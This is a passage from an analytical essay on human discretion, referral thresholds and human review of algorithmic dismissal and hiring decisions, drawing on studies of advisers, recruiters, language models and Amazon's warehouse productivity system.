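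Some recent evidence suggests that people notice important facts that an algorithm lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed records of student advising at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and five advisers met with them. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser worked out a timetable with classrooms close together. The student went on to get good grades. An algorithm using only administrative data would have missed the problem.

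Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways the recorded data couldn't explain. They estimate that about two in three interventions plausibly drew on information the software lacked. They also prove that such data alone can't establish expertise, because the same factor may influence both an adviser's action and a student's grades without the action having helped. In a randomized trial, the whole programme raised graduation rates at Georgia State, but it combined software with intensive advising. None of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit.

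Discretion should therefore help most when someone knows a decisive fact that the model lacks and can check that it is true. A manager who has worked with someone for years may know many such facts. A recruiter rereading a CV that software has already scored usually has no new facts and can only weigh the same ones differently, which experts tend to do badly. Most of the evidence against discretion comes from hiring, where decision-makers know the least about the person. None of these studies tested managers overruling software on dismissal or pay, so we can't assume the hiring results hold in the warehouse.

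### Who benefits from informal exceptions

A manager may also know a decisive fact about one worker but not about another because he has lunch with the first. His exceptions will then favour the people he is close to, even if each one is justified.

Recruiters may also favour people for reasons unrelated to the job. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2014 case study of elite professional services firms, in which shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on who got hired. This would have put applicants from a different background at a disadvantage, even if no one had decided to exclude them.

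A larger test of human discretion came in 2005, when the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. According to Huq, differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

There is little direct evidence about favouritism in informal exceptions at work. Hoffman and colleagues found that recruiters' exceptions turned out badly, but could not tell whether the recruiters had favoured people like themselves or misjudged the candidates. Exceptions in dismissal are even harder to study because they often leave no record. If a manager asks one worker for an explanation but not her colleague, the colleague may never find out.

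### A right to a better machine

Huq argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people subject to automated decisions better than a right to a human one. A well-calibrated system, as he defines it, at least doesn't rely on flawed training data and performs as well as others in its field. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. He is writing about governments, which have constitutional duties that private employers don't, but most of his reasons apply to employers as well.

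He first considers accuracy. On tasks that both people and software can do, software often makes fewer mistakes overall, so a right to a human decision would leave more people with a wrong result. Having a person check the software may not help either, because the person can introduce new mistakes while correcting old ones.

The hardest case for this argument is Catherine Taylor's. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she was refused housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that a right to appeal has to be judged by everyone who would use it, including people the system correctly turned down, some of whom would win. This objection is strong when both kinds of mistake are equally serious, but weaker when wrongly refusing someone does much more harm than wrongly approving them, as the warehouse calculation shows.

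Huq also doubts that a human decision is more dignified than a machine's. Someone who goes before an official may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may judge her in a few minutes or dislike her. With a machine, she at least avoids being looked down on. He suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than a taste, which future generations may not share.

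He would not use machines for every decision, though. They need enough past data and a measurable outcome to predict, and if no good measure of job performance exists, he thinks employers should not evaluate workers by machine. He also excludes decisions that involve ethics. These limits rule out more employment decisions than his general conclusion suggests. The studies above relied on tenure, LinkedIn profiles and supervisors' ratings because good work is hard to measure. A model could predict whether the warehouse worker's output will recover, but it is a moral question whether her employer should excuse a shortfall caused by helping colleagues.

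A more general reply is that predictive accuracy doesn't measure respect, reasons or accountability. A system that is right 97% of the time may correctly dismiss a worker and still leave her not knowing what she did wrong. Its accuracy gives the employer a reason to trust it, but gives her nothing about her own case to dispute. If a manager dismisses her, she can ask him to justify it, and he may have to do so again before his superiors or a tribunal. Many people evidently care about these things apart from errors, since the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued a human decision-maker no less when the system made fewer mistakes.

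But discretion doesn't guarantee any of these things. A recruiter who overrules a test because he and the applicant both like sailing is unlikely to tell the person he passed over. The reply therefore supports a duty to listen, give reasons and answer for the decision more than a manager's freedom to do as he thinks best. An employer could require managers to write down a reason whenever they overrule the software. Workers could then challenge the reason, and the employer could check which reasons turned out to be good ones. With dismissals, the employer could check only the decisions to keep a worker, because it would never see how the workers it dismissed would have performed.

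## Referring unusual cases to a person

A manager's judgment helps most when he knows a decisive fact that the software lacks, but an employer can't tell in advance which cases those are. If managers examined every case, the software would save them little time. Abstention is a compromise in which the system leaves some cases undecided and refers them to a person or for further assessment.

### When a referral is worth its cost

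Under a rule C. K. Chow worked out in 1970, a system should refer a case to a person when the expected penalty for a wrong decision exceeds the penalty for referral. If every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and every referral a penalty of *c*, a system choosing between two answers should decide only when the likelier answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a referral is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, so the system has to be more than 80% sure.

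Mistakes about dismissal are not equally costly, so the rule needs a separate price for each kind. Let *p* be the probability that dismissing a flagged worker is right, *W* the cost of a wrongful dismissal, *K* the cost of wrongly keeping someone, and *R* the cost of a referral. The system has three options, with these expected costs:

- dismiss: (1 − *p*) × *W*
- keep: *p* × *K*
- refer: *R* (if the manager then always decides correctly, which is optimistic)

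The system can dismiss a worker, keep them or refer the case to a manager, and it chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a wrongful dismissal costs £20,000, wrongly keeping someone costs £2,000, and a referral takes up £400 of a manager's time. If *p* is the probability that dismissal is justified, the system should dismiss workers when *p* is above 98%, keep them when it is below 20%, and refer the rest.

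Now suppose it has flagged 1,000 workers across a large company, and its estimates are accurate.

| Estimated chance that dismissal is right | Workers flagged | Workers with a good excuse |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 6 |
| 97% | 200 | 6 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 60% | 70 | 28 |
| 10% | 30 | 27 |

The cheaper a referral is, the more cases go to a manager and the fewer mistakes remain.

| Cost of a referral | Dismissed by the system | Kept by the system | Referred | Wrongly dismissed | Wrongly kept |
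|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral possible | 800 | 200 | 0 | 12 | 135 |
| £1,000 | 800 | 30 | 170 | 12 | 3 |
| £400 | 600 | 30 | 370 | 6 | 3 |
| £100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

At £400 each, hearings for the 200 workers in the 97% group cost £80,000 and save six jobs, or about £13,300 per job. Hearings for the 600 in the 99% group would also save six jobs, but at £40,000 per job, twice the assumed cost of a wrongful dismissal. Under the rule, those 600 workers therefore get no hearing, and six of them wrongly lose their jobs.

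An employer may have a fixed number of managers to hear cases rather than a price per hearing. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that minimise the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases referred below a limit. If managers could hear only 100 of these cases, they should take the 90% group, although the 60% group looks more doubtful. Without a hearing, the cheaper option in the 90% group has an expected cost of £1,800 per worker, compared with £1,200 in the 60% group, where the system would keep the workers.

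These results depend on whose costs the employer counts. Most of the harm from a wrongful dismissal falls on the worker. Even if it followed the rule perfectly, an employer that counted only its own costs, £3,000, would dismiss anyone above about 87%. It would refer 70 of the 1,000 cases and wrongly dismiss 22 people.

The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of referral vary from case to case. An employer that applied it literally would give a worker who needs an interpreter less chance of a hearing, because her hearing would cost more. An employer that wants to treat its workers alike should use the same referral cost for all of them.

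The probability estimates also have to be accurate, and in practice they never are entirely. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer.

### Confident about the wrong person

Accurate estimates would not solve the main problem. In the 99% group, the estimate is correct, yet six of the 600 workers have a good excuse and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the others. The warehouse worker could easily be one of the six. If only one in 100 people with her pick rate had been training newcomers, the system would dismiss her without a referral.

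Abstention catches cases in which the recorded facts conflict, but it can miss those in which nobody recorded the decisive fact, because they can look clear. The model's confidence estimates may also go wrong without any visible sign. If the warehouse hires 200 newcomers and asks 50 pickers to train them, a model built on the previous year's records may still give 99% confidence for all 50 pickers.

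Raising the threshold would send all 600 cases to managers. Asking the workers first would be much cheaper. Suppose the employer messages everyone in the 99% group before dismissing them and asks whether anything explains the shortfall. The six workers with good explanations reply, and so do 60 others with poor or invented excuses. Dismissal is now right for 60 of the 66 who replied, or 91%. That is below the 98% threshold, so under Chow's rule all 66 go to a manager. The hearings cost £26,400 instead of £240,000, and all six can keep their jobs.

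That calculation assumes that everyone with a good excuse replies. A worker who is in hospital or reads little English may not, and the system would then treat her silence as evidence that she had no excuse. To avoid this, the system has to treat a missing reply differently from a bad one.

### Missing evidence in job interviews

Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested that distinction on automated job interviews. A candidate for a software job who describes releasing untested code has given negative evidence, while one who never mentions testing has given no evidence. Giving both a low score would treat the second candidate's incomplete answer as proof of incompetence.

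The study used 540 synthetic interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. A language model wrote them from 60 scenarios. For each scenario, it wrote one answer that showed competence, one that showed poor practice and one that left out something necessary, each in three wordings. Alsayed set aside 216 answers from 24 scenarios for a final test.

The simplest method scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. It recommended the candidate if the average was at least 3, rejected the candidate if it was 1.5 or less, and deferred otherwise. A second method classified the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. A third also checked that the words it quoted as evidence appeared in the answer. It rejected a candidate if any criterion had verified negative evidence, recommended one only if all three had verified positive evidence,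 and deferred the rest.

The full method also had a stability check. If another set of AI-assisted judgments found that the three wordings of an answer meant the same thing, the system deferred all three unless they all received the same recommendation. Alsayed compared the results with reference decisions, also made mostly with AI. Coverage is the share of answers on which a method made a recommendation instead of deferring.

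| Method | Coverage | Disagreement with the reference, among recommendations made | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) | 62 |
| Evidence classification | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) | 16 |
| With quotation check | 90.28% | 4.10% (8 of 195) | 21 |
| With quotation and stability checks | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) | 32 |

The full method made 30 more recommendations than scoring alone and had four more disagreements with the reference. Which method is better depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a deferral.

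Under evidence classification, seven of the nine disagreements between the system and the reference concerned answers written to leave something out. In six of the nine, the system recommended a candidate whom the reference did not. So the system had most trouble identifying answers that lacked enough information, though it tended to err in the candidate's favour.

The stability check deferred 11 more answers than the quotation check alone, and 10 of those answers had agreed with the reference. The 10 came from five sets of three wordings. In each set, the reference recommended the candidate on all three wordings, while the system recommended the candidate on two and deferred on the third. The check required the same answer on all three, so it deferred the two recommendations as well. Results from an earlier round supported the check more, since 11 of the 26 extra answers it deferred had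 disagreed with the reference.

An employer couldn't use these figures to predict its own error rate. The same family of models wrote the answers and produced most of the reference decisions, so agreement may partly reflect what those models have in common. The design called for 72 test answers with too little information, but the reference decisions deferred only 22 of the 216. Either the model included more information in those answers than it was supposed to, or the reference decisions were too lenient. The study also had no data on hiring outcomes, job performance or real candidates, who leave things out because they are nervous or have misunderstood a question. As Alsayed points out, a deferral is not yet human oversight, because somebody still has to collect more evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

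### Exceptions written into the rules

An employer can avoid some referrals by writing exceptions for common excuses into the rule itself. *Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (Kiviat, Greene and Yoon, 2026) examines this practice in tenant screening. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers interviewed 88 people involved in letting homes in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. Landlords made exceptions whether they judged applicants individually or used algorithms, but those who used algorithms had to make them in advance, for a whole category of people at a time.

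Ari Waldman, reviewing the study for Jotwell, writes that a small landlord who saw a missed payment might phone the applicant to ask about it. Large landlords worked with screening companies to decide which blemishes to ignore, and imagined circumstances that would excuse them. They often ignored medical and student debt because stories about blameless people with such debt are familiar, but they made no such exception for people with less familiar stories.

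The data also limited which exceptions landlords could make. Landlords couldn't use it to distinguish tenants evicted through no fault of their own from the worst tenants, so they excused neither group. A small landlord could excuse the blameless tenants after hearing what had happened.

A warehouse that wrote exceptions this way could make one for workers who train newcomers only if supervisors recorded who was doing the training. Unlike a manager's goodwill, a written exception covers workers he dislikes, and a worker who knows about it can point to it. But somebody has to think of it first, and the people who write the rules may never have worked a shift on the floor. The reasons workers give in referred cases would be a better source of exceptions than the managers' imagination.

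### Whether a language model can make the exception

A language model can read a reason nobody anticipated, so it might make some of these exceptions without a manager. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports how 303 people and 13 language models responded to ten situations in which a policy gave a harsh or silly result. In one, a friend has asked you to buy flour for a birthday cake but to spend no more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. There, 92.3% of the people would have bought it. When a family's income was one dollar over the limit for welfare benefits, 79.1% would have approved the payments. The models nearly always refused in such cases, and how far a case fell outside the policy had little effect on most models' decisions.

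The instructions contained a policy but nothing about whether anyone could depart from it. People assumed they could, which is a tacit norm. Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference, because they mostly used the theory to justify refusing. Training worked better. After DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 50 people's explanations of their decisions, the average gap between its refusal rate and people's fell from 42.6 to 15.9 percentage points. In situations unlike those in its training, the gap was 23.6 points. An employer could likewise train a model on its own managers' explanations, though the model might also learn their prejudices.

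Strictness is not always a fault. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant. When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, most judges still overturned the conviction, while GPT-4o upheld it every time. Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not make it more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. Some newer models did respond to sympathy, but in one test Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction.

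For a second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 which state's law applied to a car accident. It gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for 61 judges, even when the law was a flexible standard that left room for judgment. Posner and Saran note that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. They also consider it a strength that judges can depart from a rule when it produces bad results.

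Unlike a defendant's charm, a worker's excuse may bear directly on whether she deserves dismissal. An employer that wants excuses to affect a model's decisions should therefore say so in its policy, and then test whether they do.

Other experiments show that models do respond to circumstances, though not always as people do. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas and found that added details typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. Most models responded most strongly to the good that breaking the rule would do, while the 132 people surveyed responded most strongly when it would help someone close to them. That tendency is a weakness in a manager because it leads to favouritism, but models have weaknesses too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), how severely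 simulated jurors judged a defendant varied with the emotion and remorse in the defendant's statement, and with how well the defendant's background fitted the juror's ideology.

Consistency is a more serious problem, because a worker shouldn't lose her job on one run of a program and keep it on the next. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) had four models handle 400 simulated requests to return goods under ambiguous parts of Amazon's policy. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases. When a model handled the same case again, it repeated its outcome between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. Some of this variation reflects the policy, since there were seven possible outcomes and human annotators also disagreed about which ones were plausible. Extraverted and neurotic customers also did slightly better, and agreeable ones slightly worse.

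Smaller models can be even less stable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had two such models each rank homeless households by need twice. The correlation between a model's two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three open models about the same moral situation in different ways and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons.

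Some larger models are much more consistent. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 rarely changed their verdict when they judged the same case again. Rewording was most likely to change a model's answer on the cases where its verdict already varied between runs. An employer could therefore run each case several times and refer it to a person if the answers differ. This would catch unstable judgments, but not a model that rejects a good excuse every time.

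Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and none involved real dismissals. They also gave the model all the facts, whereas the warehouse manager had to find out whether the worker's account was true. A model with access to the shift roster could use it to confirm some accounts, and could message the newcomers to check others.

The relative harm of the two mistakes suggests how much authority to give the model. With the figures above, keeping a worker without a hearing makes sense only if her excuse is at least 80% likely to be good. The employer could let the model drop a flag when the roster confirms that she was training newcomers, and have it send every other excuse to a manager. A model that was too strict would then waste a manager's time rather than get the worker fired.

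## What human reviewers do with a machine's recommendation

Referring a case to a person protects the worker only if that person is able and willing to reach a different answer. Suppose the company that owns the warehouse sends every recommended dismissal to a reviewer in its regional office. On Friday afternoon he has two hours to review 30 of them, or four minutes each.

A reviewer opens a warehouse worker's case. The screen first shows a recommendation to dismiss her, with a confidence of 97%, then a graph of her pick rate, a fifth below target for three weeks, and her two earlier warnings. He has to scroll down to find her reply to the second warning, which says she had been training two new colleagues. By then he has read three things that count against her, and her reply looks like an excuse. If he had read it first, he might have thought her pick rate was normal for someone training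 others.

Suppose a manager has two hours to review 30 recommendations to fire workers. He can agree with a recommendation in one click. To disagree, he has to check the worker's account with her shift supervisor, then fill in a form that goes to his own boss. If agreeing takes two minutes and an inquiry takes 20, he has time to look into three cases and must confirm the other 27. If five of the 30 recommendations are wrong, at least two people will lose their jobs unfairly, however good his judgment is.

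A reviewer has more to lose by rejecting the system's recommendation than by accepting it. If he keeps a worker the system recommended dismissing and her output stays low, there is a record that he overruled the system. If he wrongly confirms a dismissal, she leaves and nobody finds out how she would have done.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a person needs to oversee an AI system. To notice a problem, a reviewer must have the relevant information, spot it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, the reviewer needs authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible in the time available. The paper warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly. The reviewer in the regional office has the authority to save the worker's job but lacks most of the other requirements.

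### Supervisors who could override

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, about a warehouse worker who had complained of his dismissal. *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees* (Lecher, 2019), published in The Verge, made the letter public. According to Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity*, the lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" based on it "without input from supervisors".

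Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. The company went further in KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, saying it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees. It said its lawyer had made a mistake and that it was correcting the record with the Board.

The letter and Amazon's first reply could both be accurate. If the system issued terminations that supervisors could stop, termination was the default, and a supervisor's part might range from a careful decision to none at all. Determining how much supervisors actually decided would require knowing how often they stopped terminations, how much notice they got, and how the company treated those who stopped many.

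KUOW also reports that managers could intervene earlier, when the system triggered a warning because a worker had missed a target or left her station without explanation. The manager asked for the reason and could stop the warning if the answer was good enough. But according to the letter, the system terminated a worker automatically after several warnings. A manager who let a warning through on a busy day might have thought it a minor matter, but several such decisions could lead to a dismissal without anyone having considered whether the worker should lose her job.

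Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, uses the term quasi-automation for a process in which a person formally takes part but only rubber-stamps the machine's output. Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that laws can encourage organisations to add such a person if they restrict decisions only when these are solely automated.

### Why people defer to software

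Quasi-automation comes from how an organisation arranges the reviewer's job. But even a reviewer with plenty of time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Green describes two kinds of resulting error. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by confirming the dismissal after reading the worker's reply. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no alert. If the screen has no warning for faulty scanners, he may never ask whether a scanner was broken. Experts make these errors too, and the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

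Some deference is sensible because nobody has time to check everything. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how such deference can make decisions worse. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer. Checking a case always reveals the right answer but lowers the reviewer's payoff by *C*, which is between 0 and ½. If the recommendation has a probability *p* of being right, the reviewer expects *p* from following it and 1 − *C* from checking, and so checks only when *p* is below 1 − *C*.

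Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a reviewer, a wrong one is worth 0, and the effort of checking a case takes away 0.1. If the system is right in 80% of cases and he can't tell which, he checks all of them and makes no mistakes. The employer then buys a better system that is right in 92% of cases. The reviewer stops checking, because he now gets 0.92 per case without checking and 0.90 with it. But 8% of his decisions are now wrong, so the workers are worse off than under the weaker system. If the employer reduced the effort of checking to 0.05, the reviewer would start checking again.

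In the full model, the system's confidence varies from case to case, so the reviewer checks the cases where it is low and lets the rest through. He therefore doesn't check the cases of people like the six workers with good excuses in the earlier example's 99% group. The model's assumption that he always finds the right answer when he tries is generous.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the idea in the early 2020s on 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had measured people's maths skills, so every decision had a known right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

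A quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were correct about 75%, about 85% or over 99% of the time, and they knew which figure applied. For the first 12 applications, recruiters learned after each decision whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

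| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

In the experiment, recruiters with good AI and recruiters with poor AI differed in accuracy by one percentage point, and a gap that size would arise by chance about half the time even if the two AIs had the same effect (*p* = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, the group with poor AI did better by about 0.2 points, which is borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 to 0.06). Yet people usually cite the experiment as showing that good AI makes recruiters lazy and that they do worse with it than with poor AI.

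The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so it would be more accurate to say the weaker AI made people work harder, though the extra ten seconds didn't gain them much.

Collins (2024) argues in *Human-AI collaboration* that the usual reading misses the larger effect. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time. They rejected about 26% of its recommendations although only about 15% were wrong, so at least 11 of every 26 rejections must have been mistakes. Recruiters using the nearly perfect AI still overruled it about 15% of the time. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

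Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the difference between the two groups. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that it had performed "well" and made "some". These phrases might have influenced the recruiters more than the percentages did. If so, an employer could keep reviewers alert by describing a good system more modestly.

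Experienced recruiters gained more than inexperienced ones from the weaker AI but less from the nearly perfect one, apparently because they were more inclined to trust their own judgment.

Collins's advice makes sense for the task in the experiment, where recruiters saw only parts of a CV and couldn't ask the applicant anything. The experiment didn't test what reviewers do when they can get new information, for example by phoning a shift supervisor.

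### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct a system that favours one racial group. It analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group.

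Participants first chose without AI, then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked CVs. Some participants saw bias that matched American stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse. These results are for high-status jobs such as sales engineer or nurse practitioner.

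| AI's recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices showed almost exactly the same bias. When the bias was severe, participants resisted it about one time in ten for high-status jobs and slightly more often for low-status jobs such as housekeeper. Their own prejudices can't explain this pattern, because they followed the AI whichever group it favored.

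Because the four candidates were about equally qualified, a participant who used the AI to break a tie made no obvious mistake in any single scenario. The unfairness appears only across many choices, so a reviewer who sees one vacancy at a time may be unable to notice it, even with more time.

Distrusting the AI didn't reliably protect people from its bias either. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, the likelihood of favouring White candidates for high-status jobs still fell by 44.6% when the AI was severely biased against those candidates. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. They may have recognised only the more familiar kind of bias.

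Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, while others took it afterwards. The test, a type some employers use in bias training, measured how quickly participants paired words and pictures linked to race and to social status. Those who took it first selected Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13% more often. This result is promising but uncertain, because none of the comparisons between specific groups was statistically significant. Participants' scores did not predict their choices, so if the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes.

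The participants came from an online panel, and few had much hiring experience. Professional recruiters might resist a machine's recommendations more, though Dell'Acqua's recruiters did not show good judgment about when to do so. The question affects many applicants, since only 21% of companies in a 2024 Resume Builder survey cited by Wilson and colleagues rejected applicants without human review.

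### What the number of overrides hides

An employer may count how often its reviewers overrule the system to show that they are doing their job, but reviewers can appear independent even when most of their reversals are wrong. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. He saves 20 people who should have kept their jobs and about 48 who should have been dismissed, so fewer than a third of his 68 reversals are correct.

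The table compares him with two other reviewers who also reverse 68 recommendations. One picks them at random. The other checks the shift roster and so finds most of the people with good excuses.

| Result for 1,000 recommendations | Wrongly dismissed | Wrongly kept | All mistakes | Penalty points if a wrongful dismissal counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Reviewer who picks at random | 47 | 65 | 112 | 535 |
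| Reviewer in the example | 30 | 48 | 78 | 348 |
| Reviewer who checks the roster | 5 | 23 | 28 | 73 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 6.8%. The reviewer in the example makes more mistakes than the system would have made alone, but he still does some good if a wrongful dismissal is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping someone. The reviewer who chooses at random which recommendations to override does harm whether the two kinds of mistake are counted equally or weighted this way.

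Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its recommendations. That sign can be useful. If an employer knows from other evidence that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and its reviewers reverse none, they are missing every error. But if the employer sets a target for how often reviewers override the algorithm, they can meet it by reversing a few recommendations at random every week.

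### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can do little about a system's mistakes can still take the blame for them, which protects the company that set up the process and the vendor that sold the software. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If the warehouse worker challenges her dismissal, the company can name the reviewer who confirmed it without mentioning that he had four minutes to review her case.

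Amazon's reply similarly implied that supervisors, if they could override every termination, shared responsibility for the dismissals in Baltimore. But the company had developed the productivity measure and tied its targets to things such as customer demand, according to Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers*. A supervisor's share of the blame would depend on whether he knew a termination was coming and had the time and backing to stop it.

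Green gives the example of a man whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

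This is part of Green's wider case against relying on human oversight. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a reviewer makes flawed systems seem safe, so officials adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

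Human review lets an organisation defend a system in two incompatible ways. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers get. The agency praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when people raised concerns, the agency described the output as a "second opinion" that staff would review. An employer could do the same by telling its shareholders that software makes better decisions than managers, and its workers that managers make the decisions.

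Green would move scrutiny to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. A private employer has no electorate, so a union, works council or regulator would have to take the public's place.

Most of Green's evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from courts and police forces. He also cites a study of a Pennsylvania child welfare agency whose staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors, so oversight doesn't always fail. Some of his advice is hard for employers to follow. He says that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm, but an employer can't add every possible excuse to a dismissal system in advance. It could still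 stop using the software to decide dismissals and use it only to suggest whom a manager should talk to.

### Designing a better review

Green thinks better design could improve human oversight somewhat, but he doubts it could remove the problem. One reason is that organisations usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

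Explaining the system's reasoning to reviewers helps less than one might expect. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a personnel selection task in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice.

The reviewer could read the record and the worker's account and write down a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this order improved people's use of algorithms. It keeps the figure of 97% from influencing how he reads the evidence. But if the employer sends him only cases in which the system recommends dismissal, he already knows the recommendation. The employer would have to mix in other cases, perhaps old ones in which managers decided to keep the worker. The reviewer may also abandon a good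 provisional decision when he sees that the software disagrees, so the employer should keep his provisional and final decisions and compare them.

The roster, the maintenance log and the shift supervisor can each supply independent evidence that the system lacked. A second report calculated from the same pick counts would agree with the first without corroborating it. In the example above, the reviewer who checked the roster saved 45 of the 50 people, compared with 20 for the reviewer who didn't. An employer can make this check much easier by having somebody attach the roster to every case before it reaches the reviewer. Dell'Acqua's model implies that the reviewer is then more likely to look at it.

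**Seeded test cases.** An employer can measure how well its reviewers do by adding cases with known answers, such as past dismissals that later proved to be mistakes. The test also needs correct recommendations, because a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score if every recommendation were wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an unqualified fifth candidate whom the AI never recommended served as a test of this kind. Participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 scenarios (15%), which the researchers excluded from the analysis.

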